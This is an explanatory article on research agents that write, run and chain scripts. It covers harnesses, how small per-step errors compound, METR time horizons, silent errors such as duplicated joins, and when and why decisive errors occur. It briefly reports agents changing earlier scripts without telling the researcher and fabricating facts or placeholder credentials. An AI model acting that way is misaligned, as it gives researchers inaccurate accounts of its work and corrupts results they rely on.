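# AI agents that write, run and chain their own scripts in research: errors, audit and traceability

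## What does an AI agent do when it writes, runs and chains scripts?

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained to produce text in reply to text) that works in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. In research computing, most of these actions are commands and scripts, which are short programs that load data, transform it and run statistics on it. Researchers who ask a chatbot for a script still run the code themselves and decide what to do with the output, but an agent can do these steps too. Given a dataset and a question, it can write a script, run it, read the output, write a second script that works on that output, and continue for hours unsupervised. The result may be a cleaned data file, a figure or a whole paper with tables. Anyone who relies on such a paper also relies on scripts that no person wrote and perhaps no person has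 read.

### An example with five scripts

In an invented but routine example, a researcher wants to know whether patients with high blood pressure who come to more follow-up visits have lower blood pressure a year later. The hospital has a database of 10,000 such patients, and the researcher has put visits.csv, a table with one row per clinic visit, in a project folder. The researcher gives an agent the question and access to the database and folder, and asks for a short report. When the agent finishes, the folder contains five scripts.

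| Script | What it does | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| download.py | fetches the patient data | hospital database | patients_raw.csv |
| clean.py | removes duplicates and impossible values | patients_raw.csv | patients_clean.csv |
| join.py | counts each patient's visits and adds the count | patients_clean.csv, visits.csv | analysis.csv |
| regress.py | fits a regression of later blood pressure on visits, age and starting blood pressure | analysis.csv | estimates.csv |
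| report.py | writes the report | estimates.csv | report.pdf |

Every script after the first reads a file that the previous one wrote. Scripts can also depend on the model's earlier conclusions, which are harder to see. For example, after running clean.py, the model may have noted that each patient now appears only once, and join.py then relies on this without checking it. That conclusion exists only in the text the model produced between the two scripts. The source of a number in report.pdf can be unclear too, because the model writes the report's sentences and may have typed the number itself instead of using code to take it from estimates.csv.

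### The loop

None of the five scripts exists when the run starts. A run is one complete execution of the agent, from the instruction to the final output. First, the harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a text called the context. It contains the researcher's instruction, some standing rules and a description of the available tools, such as one that runs a command and one that edits a file. The harness sends the context to the model, which may reply with a plan followed by a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in the folder. The harness runs the command and adds the printed output to the context. That completes one step, and the harness then calls the model again with the longer context.

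The next reply might contain all of download.py and a request to save and run it. If the script crashes, the error message goes into the context, and the model's next reply usually contains a repaired version. If the script finishes, the model receives whatever it printed, such as the number of rows and the first five of them, and uses this to write clean.py. The model receives no data on the other 9,995 patients unless a script prints or summarises it. The run stops when the model replies without requesting another action or when the harness enforces a limit on time or steps.

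*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) credits ReAct, an earlier method that alternates model reasoning with actions, with formalising this cycle. It also notes that a language model alone does not loop and so is not yet an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the model as a learned function from a context to an output. The harness handles everything else: which information reaches the model, which tools it may call, where the state of the work is kept, how outputs come back, what happens after a failure and when the run may stop. For example, Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

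Gertler and colleagues split the harness into eight components. The distinction between two of them, sandboxing and permissions, matters for research data. Sandboxing sets technical limits on what the agent's code can access, for instance only the project folder and the hospital database. Permissions determine what the agent may do within those limits without asking. An agent can overwrite patients_raw.csv without leaving the sandbox, and only a permission rule could prevent that. Two other components keep the records needed for any later check. One logs the agent's tool calls, and the other saves checkpoints, which are states the run can return to.

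The context has a limited size, which matters in long runs. In *With Great Powers*, a guide to agents for social scientists, Paci warns that models become less reliable as the context fills up. Harnesses therefore often compact it, replacing earlier turns with a summary. By the time the agent writes report.py, the output of download.py may be reduced to one line of that summary or missing from it.

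The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved six of 50 tasks (12%) in one harness and one (2%) in another. The ratio is rough because the counts are small and the comparison did not equalise computing effort. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the computations of published papers, the older model GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for the benchmark and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. Both models and their scores are out of date, but there is no reason to think that newer models have made the harness irrelevant. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) emphasises that a harness update can change which tools an agent has or when its loop ends, even if the model stays the same. A description of a method that names only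 the model is therefore incomplete.

### Steps fixed in advance and steps chosen during the run

Scientists chained scripts long before there were agents. Workflow managers such as Snakemake, Nextflow, Galaxy and Pegasus usually work from a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each processing step to the steps that need its output, and no path leads back to its start. A person specifies the graph, and the manager then runs the steps, moves data between machines and handles failures. According to *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), execution is largely a solved problem, and these systems make it reproducible. However, as *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes, someone has to define the whole graph before anything runs, which leaves little room to adapt the workflow to the data.

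With an agent, the graph takes shape during the run, because the next task depends on how the model interprets the last output. Older software could also adapt during a run. Colmena, for example, picks its next simulations based on earlier results, but it follows rules that a person programmed beforehand, as Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*. If clean.py reports that a fifth of the later blood pressure readings are missing, an agent may, without a rule set in advance, drop those patients, fill the gaps with estimates or go back to the database for another table of readings.

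Zheng and colleagues measured what this looks like in practice on a Harvard computing cluster, from logs covering 7 July to 1 August 2026. Agents often submitted a trial job, inspected its early output, cancelled it and submitted a revised one. They cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, while human users cancelled 2.3%. Going from one submission through inspection and editing to the next took agents a median of 16.3 minutes and people 30.1. (The people who use agents may do different work from those who don't, which could explain part of the gap.)

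A second run on the same instruction may take a different path. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and each reply becomes part of the context for all later ones, so a small early difference can grow into a different analysis. For example, one run might drop patients with missing readings, while another fills in the missing values. Both would produce five scripts and a plausible report, but the coefficients would differ. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) distinguishes a reusable workflow template from the graph that a particular run realises. An agent working freely from an instruction has no template, so only the record of the run shows what the workflow was.

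Developers can limit this freedom. An agent that organises its work purely by free-form prompting may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a fixed graph that sets the order of the steps, with agents working inside the individual nodes. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* goes further and uses the language model only to work out what the researcher wants. Ordinary code then builds the workflow, so identical intents yield identical workflows. Either design would make the blood pressure study more predictable, but would cope less well with anything in the data that its developers had not anticipated.

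### Errors, records and checks

An error is a step that does something other than what the task requires, such as a join that drops every patient without a visit. A failure is a run whose final output does not do what the researcher asked. A run can contain an error and still succeed, for example if clean.py crashes over a misspelt column name and the agent fixes it in the next version. A run can also fail even though every script finished normally and produced a tidy report.

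The trace is the chronological record of the agent's messages, commands and outputs, including abandoned attempts such as a first regression that the agent later replaced. Provenance is the record of the inputs, code and actions that produced an artifact, which is anything the run leaves behind. For estimates.csv, it would list the versions of regress.py and analysis.csv that produced it. Versions matter because agents change earlier work. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) gives the case of a script in Step 2 of a project that makes a data file for Step 8. An agent later modifies the script without alerting the researcher, so the Step 8 result is out of date. The same happens in the blood pressure study if the agent edits clean.py after the regression has run. The folder still contains estimates.csv, but the scripts there would no longer produce it.

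Traceability means being able to follow a result back to its origin, for example from a coefficient printed in report.pdf to estimates.csv, and then to the script, data and run that produced it. Recording good provenance for every file in the harness does not guarantee this, because if the model typed the coefficient into the report, there is no link between the sentence and estimates.csv.

An agent's analysis can be repeated in two ways. A colleague can rerun the five saved scripts on the same data, without an agent, and should get the same coefficient. The colleague can also give an agent the original instruction again, and may well get a different analysis. Barnes uses "reproducible" for results that others can recover from the data and scripts, independently of the AI. A "replayable" project also publishes the agent's instruction files, the conversation transcript and the models used,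 so that later researchers can reconstruct how the code came about. Neither property makes a result correct, because a script with a mistake in it gives the same wrong number every time.

In an audit, someone other than the producer checks whether the work happened as reported. To check the statement "the regression adjusts for age", an auditor would first look for age in regress.py. The auditor would then need a trace or provenance, not just the code, to establish that this version of the script, and no earlier one, produced the published coefficient.

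### Research agents at the end of 2026

The systems in use differ mainly in how much a person decides during the work. General coding agents, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Copilot, come from software engineering, and researchers use them for anything that needs code. End-to-end "AI scientist" systems attempt the whole research process. Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which gave the category its name, goes from an initial idea to a draft paper and a simulated review, and Denario goes from an idea to a written paper. Other systems leave the direction to a scientist. Google's Co-Scientist, for instance, generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses for researchers to pursue.

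The boundaries depend as much on use as on the product. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls a system an autonomous research agent if the system, not a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. A coding agent would qualify if it worked on the blood pressure question alone, but not if the researcher dictated each step. Most use seems to lie in between. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, across all occupations, and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

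AI in the broad sense is now common in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, and nearly half said they use some form of AI every day, including chatbots and specialised prediction models. That share may be too high, because the scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

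Figures for agents in particular are scarcer. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists used a coding agent more than once a week in early 2026. The share was 39% among economists and 6% among public health researchers. By October, regular use had reached 40% among the social scientists surveyed for the follow-up, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). The respondents had signed up for a study that offered access to Claude, so they probably used agents more than others in their professions. On the Harvard cluster, 19.5% of users ran coding agents in July 2026. These users submitted 55.8% of the jobs, some of them possibly by hand.

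Full autonomy is rarer. *Agentic AI in Research*, the Kempner Institute's handbook page for Harvard researchers, describes fully autonomous research agents as "still largely at the pilot stage" and says the most valuable uses are often in a single stage of a project, directed by a scientist. Autonomy has advanced faster in mathematics because a proof can be checked against formal rules. The blood pressure study has no such rules, and Barnes notes that even the AI Scientist and Denario still rely on people to evaluate their results.

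## How quickly do small errors add up over many steps?

Suppose the agent in the blood pressure study takes 100 steps to write, run and repair its five scripts, and gets each step right 99% of the time, which would be an excellent score on most tests of single answers. The chance that the whole run is free of errors is only 37%.

### The compounding formula

If every step has the same probability e of an error, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, then one step goes right with probability 1 − e, two in a row with probability (1 − e)², and all n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error per step, the probability that 100 steps all go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

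The half-life is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to 50%. It equals ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), where e is the error rate per step, which gives about 69 steps for an error rate of 1%. The average number of steps up to the first error is higher (1/e, or 100) because a minority of runs continue for very many steps without an error.

| Error rate per step | Error-free after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Half-life in steps |
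|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% | almost 0% | 34 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

When the error rate per step, e, is small, the chance of completing n steps without an error depends almost entirely on e times n, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows runs ten times as long with the same chance of success. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step barely shows on a test of single steps, but it raises the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without an error from 69 to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and reports that models failed at many-step tasks even when given a correct plan. A run of a million steps would need an error rate below 0.00007% for an even chance of success. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*,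 Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed a puzzle of that length by splitting it into single moves and having several model calls vote on each.

Steps are rarely equally hard, so the general formula multiplies each step's own probability of success. If 99 steps each have an error rate of 0.1% and one difficult join has a rate of 30%, the run is error-free 63% of the time, and most of the risk comes from the join.

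The per-step error rate e also depends on what counts as a step. An agent that writes one long script takes fewer steps than an agent that writes ten short ones, but each step has more room for error, so a value of e means little unless the kind of step is specified. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a task's length by the smallest number of actions an ideal agent would need. By that measure, an agent that takes 50 actions on a task that needs only a few has still done a short task.

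### Errors that the agent repairs

The calculation so far assumes that errors are never corrected, but an agent sees the output of its scripts and fixes many of its own mistakes. Successful runs contain many of these repairs. If the agent catches and fixes a share d of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors per step is e(1 − d). With e = 1% and d = 90%, that rate is 0.1%, and the chance of a clean result after 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Fixing 90% of errors therefore improves that chance as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many errors.

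Repairs can go wrong too. If one fix in 20 introduces a new error that the agent misses, the 90% becomes 86%.

A bigger problem is that d is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose that four errors in five crash the script and the fifth produces no message. An agent that fixes every crash and misses every silent error has d = 80%, which leaves an error rate of 0.2% and a clean result in 82% of 100-step runs. Improving how it handles crashes would not raise that figure, because the remaining errors are all silent.

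### When the errors are not independent

Applying the formula to an average error rate understates success when the error rate varies between tasks. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks (e = 0) and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but average success at 100 steps is 57% rather than 37%, because all runs on the easy tasks succeed and so do 13% of those on the hard ones. At 500 steps, the formula with e = 1% gives less than 1%, but average success is 50%, because all runs on the easy tasks succeed and almost all runs on the hard ones fail.

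When the runs are pooled, the error rate also falls as they go on, even though no agent becomes more careful. It drops from 1% at the first step to about 0.23% at step 100 among the runs that are still clean, because most of the runs on hard tasks have gone wrong by then.

An error can also make later errors more likely. If clean.py leaves two rows for some patients and the model has noted that each patient appears once, every later script inherits the mistake, and the model may misread their output as well. Suppose the error rate per step rises from 1% to 5% after the first error. The share of 100-step runs with no errors stays at 37%, because the higher rate applies only after an error, but the average number of errors in a flawed run rises from 1.6 to 3.9. Fixing one error in such a run will therefore probably leave others.

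Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when the context already contained their own mistakes, an effect they named self-conditioning. Models that reason at length before they answer mostly did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current agents than for the chat models of 2025. However well the model reasons, though, a wrong data file stays in the folder, where later scripts can still use it.

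### Half-lives and time horizons

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software tasks and ran agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time human experts need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and the agent itself usually needs much less time. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues credit this mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which correspond to a lower e and a higher d.

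Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this decline follows the compounding formula, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Under this model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, which survival analysis calls a constant hazard rate. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

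If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon in METR's data should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a half-life of 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured value was 15 minutes, a decent match for noisy data. The same rule puts the 99% horizon at about a seventieth of the half-life, or less than one minute for this model. Humans did not fit as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, or eight half-lives, but the measured rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve mixes people of different ability.

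Horizons have since grown to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If horizons are treated as half-lives, 59 minutes corresponds to a failure rate of 1.2% per human minute and 12 hours to 0.1%, roughly the step from the second row of the table to the third. The 12-hour estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a human eight hours or more. Since May, METR has warned on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite.

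The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time moved by less than 10%. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dates from 20 November. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

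The time a task takes a person is not a uniform measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily outside this range. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If difficulty rises this unevenly with task length, a constant failure rate per human minute can't be exactly right.

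### Does the hazard rise or fall during a task?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard and adopted a reanalysis that fits a Weibull curve. On this curve, the probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the overall scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls during the task when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to 0.37 for humans.

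Switching from a constant hazard to a Weibull with k = 0.6 matters most at high reliability. If an agent's 50% horizon is two hours, its 99% horizon is 1.7 minutes under a constant hazard and six seconds under the Weibull. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". A researcher who needs 99% reliability can't work out a safe task length from a 50% horizon.

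A k of 0.6 does not necessarily mean that agents make fewer errors as they get further into a task. Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would make the overall hazard fall even if the hazard were constant within each task, as in the example with rates of 0 and 2%. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if a log-logistic curve declines gently enough, as it does for nearly all recent models in METR's current data, the hazard within each task could be constant, falling or rising and still produce exactly the same curve.

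Running each task several times helps show whether failures come from the task itself or from random errors. METR reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Across METR's data, according to a count that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs are unanimous, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. The risk of failure therefore depends largely on which task the agent gets and much less on bad luck at a random step, so rerunning an agent on a task it can't do will mostly produce more failures.

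Zhao also uses repeated runs to estimate how the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the two-hour task should succeed less often than that. In METR's newer data, the results for nine of the ten strongest models fit a rising hazard, the opposite of Ord's second conclusion. But none of the ten fits this pattern when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. The inference also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which METR's data cannot test.

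Zhao tested that last assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and at each step had to multiply the previous result by one coefficient and add another. There were 100 chains, each with a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model ran each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The average error rate per step on those same steps rose from about 0.6% to 1.4%. If errors were independent, at least 76% of the long runs would get all 48 steps right, but Zhao's figures imply that no more than about 22% did.

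Most of the extra errors came from the longer lists of coefficients, which added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to the prompt. In another of Zhao's experiments, restarting from the correct result of step 24 lowered the error rate in the second half to that of a short task. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger effect at 48 and 96 steps. These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the numbers do not apply to a frontier agent that runs scripts. But short trial runs can probably still mislead, because an agent that handles three scripts without a mistake may do worse on those same three when they are the first of 30 in a project.

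Agent studies also find that failures cluster. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, describe a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that derailed into a loop and rarely recovered, with no clear link to the context filling up. Other work they cite found measurable signs of trouble in coding runs before they failed, which would not happen if each error arose at random. In more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 variants and Claude models, Wang and colleagues found that faulty plans and forgotten instructions made up a growing share of failures as tasks got longer.

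Chen and colleagues conclude that independent compounding is a useful null model, or baseline for comparing data, but not an established law. That seems right. The formula shows why tiny error rates matter in long runs and how much a given improvement could help, but it predicts individual runs poorly because real errors depend on the task, its length and one another.

### A wrong run and a wrong number

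These figures measure the chance that a run fails or contains an error, not how far off the final number is. If join.py loses three of the 10,000 patients, the coefficient for follow-up visits will hardly change. But if regress.py uses the change in blood pressure with its sign reversed, that one error makes a benefit look like a harm.

The formula (1 − e)ⁿ underestimates the chance of success because it counts every error as a failure, and some errors don't change the answer. If only one uncaught error in five does, a 1% error rate per step means a 0.2% chance per step of an error that changes the answer. A 100-step run would then give the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 37% if every error changed it.

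Ten steps that each inflate a value by 1% inflate it by 10.5% in total. If each step is instead equally likely to raise or lower the value by 1%, the errors partly cancel and the typical total error is about 3%. In a chain like Zhao's, where each step multiplies the previous result by a coefficient, an early error grows or shrinks with every multiplication. After ten steps, a coefficient of 2 makes the error 1,024 times as large, while a coefficient of one half almost eliminates it. A long chain that almost certainly contains an error can therefore still give an accurate number, even though a single error can make the result of a short chain wildly wrong.

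A small numerical error can also change which analysis an agent runs. Suppose the agent fills in missing blood pressure readings if more than 20% are missing, and otherwise drops the patients without readings. A miscount that moves the share from 19.8% to 20.2% then leads to a different analysis and a different coefficient.

### Finished and correct

A completion rate of 100% is compatible with any rate of correct results, because a run can finish with a wrong result. If an agent errs at 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors, and the remaining errors are all silent, then 100 runs of 100 steps will all finish, but about ten will contain an undetected error. The folders from those runs will hold the same five scripts and the same kind of report as the others.

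Automatic tests for software miss many errors. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real programs, Chen and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 30% of the fixes that passed the tests behaved differently from the human fix, though some of these may be acceptable alternatives. Another benchmark counted empty replies as successes. METR also scores its tasks automatically, and it reports that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead.

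Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, an open-ended task, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The blood pressure report is closer to this kind of work than to a bug fix, because the hospital has no test that would distinguish a correct coefficient from a wrong one.

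## Where do errors enter a run, and why do they stay hidden?

Agents usually fix errors that crash a script. A silent error produces no message, so the next script runs on the faulty output. In the blood pressure study, a single silent error could turn an inconclusive result into a publishable one.

### A join that adds 300 rows

Suppose the researcher restricts the study to 1,000 patients. To add each patient's number of visits, join.py builds a table of counts from visits.csv. It computes the totals correctly but leaves in a column that names the clinic. The 300 patients who went to two clinics therefore get two rows each, both with the same total. When the script joins this table to patients_clean.csv, the result has 1,300 rows. The software raises no error, because many joins are supposed to produce several rows per person. Then regress.py and report.py run and exit normally too.

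The regression now treats 1,300 rows as 1,300 patients. Its t-value is the coefficient divided by the standard error, which measures how uncertain the coefficient is, and researchers usually call a result significant if the t-value is beyond 1.96 in either direction. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows. If the correct t-value, leaving aside its sign, is 1.80, the duplicated file gives

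1.80 × √(1,300 / 1,000) ≈ 2.05.

The p-value drops from about 0.07 to 0.04, and the link between visits and blood pressure appears in the report as significant. Under the same formula, 186 extra rows would have been enough to make it significant.

This calculation assumes that the 300 duplicated patients resemble the other 700 in visits, age and blood pressure, so the coefficient and the scatter around the regression line stay the same. In a real hospital, people who use two clinics probably have more visits than the rest, and the coefficient would shift as well. Even if the duplicated patients did resemble the rest, a file like this one would produce a "significant" result about 10% of the time instead of 5% when visits had no effect.

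An agent's script can run without an error message and still give a wrong result. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying how to match the rows, and got a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. In another case, a join kept only the years that appeared in both tables, which lost a year of data. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) lists similar failures, such as a query that runs cleanly but groups by the wrong key, or a patient group selected by date of visit instead of date of diagnosis.

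Normal-looking wrong results also seem to be the usual way for a data analysis to fail. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs in which the agent DS-STAR had scored zero on one of three data-analysis benchmarks. In 405 (70%), it had delivered a normal-looking wrong result. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions about Eurostat data, three times each. When the model was given only the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, 71 of the 90 programs ran properly, but 46 of those (65%) gave a wrong answer. Most had selected the wrong slice of the data. A description of the dataset's codes reduced the share of wrong answers to 33%, and allowing up to three attempts reduced it to between 21% and 23%. Most of the remaining errors concerned the unit or the shape of the answer.

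In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built simulations of factories. All failed attempts were silent errors, except those that hit a time or step limit. Half of the 30 silent errors were the same mistake. The agent stopped two machines for their operator's break but did not stop the operator, so the simulation counted the break as work and showed the operator busy 94% of the time instead of 88%.

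### When the decisive error happens

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the timing of errors. It examines runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, with automatic tests of the final result. The runs used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three harnesses. Zhao and colleagues dropped incomplete runs and tasks that lacked results for some combinations of model and harness, which left 1,794 runs on 89 tasks. Of these runs, 1,184 had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then checked those for every failed run against the full trace.

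For each failure, they marked three steps. The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, determined the outcome, even if smaller errors came before it. The point of no recovery is the step after which the agent never got back on course, though it might have with better luck. The third step is where the first visible sign of a problem appeared, such as an error message or a failed check.

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no recovery around step 12, and the median first sign of the error around step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so half of these runs had gone wrong by about a quarter of that length. The delay may be longer than these medians suggest, because the median for the first sign leaves out runs that never showed one.

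When Zhao and colleagues measured the gap within each run, they found that the median agent had only one step in which to recover, so most chances to intervene are very short. In 39% of failed runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Subtracting the medians, 7 from 12, gives a misleading gap of five steps because they come from separate distributions.

One of their cases shows how an agent can pass all three points without doing anything that looks strange. GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing git repository, a folder where the program git keeps a history of changes. At step 2 it ran a command meant to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, which usually means success on a command line. The agent therefore assumed it was in the repository, but it was still in the starting folder. The search had probably found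 nothing, which turned the instruction into "move to the current folder", a valid command.

At step 6 the agent ran two git commands, again without visible output, and settled on the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues mark this as the point of no recovery. From step 7 to step 22 the agent wrote all the pages of the site, with no error in any step. At step 23 it tried to add the finished pages to the repository, and git returned "not a git repository". The decisive error had occurred 21 steps earlier, and printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed it.

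*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Villanova University, found a similar pattern in multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and send each other messages. The study analysed 95 failed runs and looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The median position of that fault was 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the wrong output was another 67% of the run.

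This result is less secure than the first. A language model (Claude) did all the annotation, and the study reports no human check of its labels. Nearly all of the runs come from an older collection of question-answering tasks. Many of the runs are only about ten steps long, and in some the harness, not an agent, produced the final answer. People had already marked a decisive step in 88 of the runs, which allows a useful outside comparison. Claude placed the origin of the error at the same step in 40 of them, at an earlier step in 37 and at a later one in 11. Where Claude chose an earlier step, the plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and an agent merely acted on it at the step people had marked.

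Errors can also enter later in a run. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, annotated 486 failed runs from customer-service and programming tasks and found that the decisive error often came in the middle or late part of the run. In these tasks, agents spend many steps questioning a customer or reading code before they make the choices that matter. This is consistent with the early errors in Terminal-Bench if the main risk arises when the agent first decides how to interpret the task or the data. Agents do that almost at once in Terminal-Bench, but they would do it several times in the blood pressure study, since each new file requires another decision about what its rows and columns mean.

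Some failures may have no single decisive error. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and bioinformatics and found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, assigned a decisive error to all 1,184 of their failures. Part of this difference must come from the labelling rules, so "step 7" is better read as "early" than as a reliable measurement.

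### What causes it

Zhao and colleagues also classified the cause of each decisive error.

| Group | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | Acting on an unchecked assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
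| | Acting before any basic check | 3.7% |
| Lack of ability (32.8%) | Missing knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Reasonable plan, faulty execution | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Obstacle outside the agent's control | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

In the largest group, the agent had the information it needed or could have obtained it with a simple command. For instance, an agent running on Gemini had to set up a shared folder at a particular location. It tried to use sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, and found that sudo was not installed, so it concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. It built the folder in its home directory instead, set all the access rules, and checked them there. The rules were correct, but the folder was in the wrong place. The home directory belonged to the administrator account, so the agent probably had all the rights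 it needed from the start.

Misused information accounted for between 44% and 80% of failures in each of the 21 combinations of model and harness. These shares don't show that knowledge is unimportant. If a new model makes fewer errors of ignorance, the share of failures from misused information will rise even if their number stays the same. The number of failures also depends on the model. The 21 combinations passed 19% to 45% of the tasks, whereas the more recent runs that Rahman and colleagues used for Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a success rate of 82%. Nobody has repeated the full annotation on the newer failures.

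The Villanova categories are different, but the findings are similar. In 42% of the runs, the original fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in another 11% an agent misread or dropped something it had observed. Fabrication was the second-largest class, at 26%. For example, an agent stated a fact it had never looked up, or passed placeholder text to a tool instead of a real access key, and the tool still reported success.

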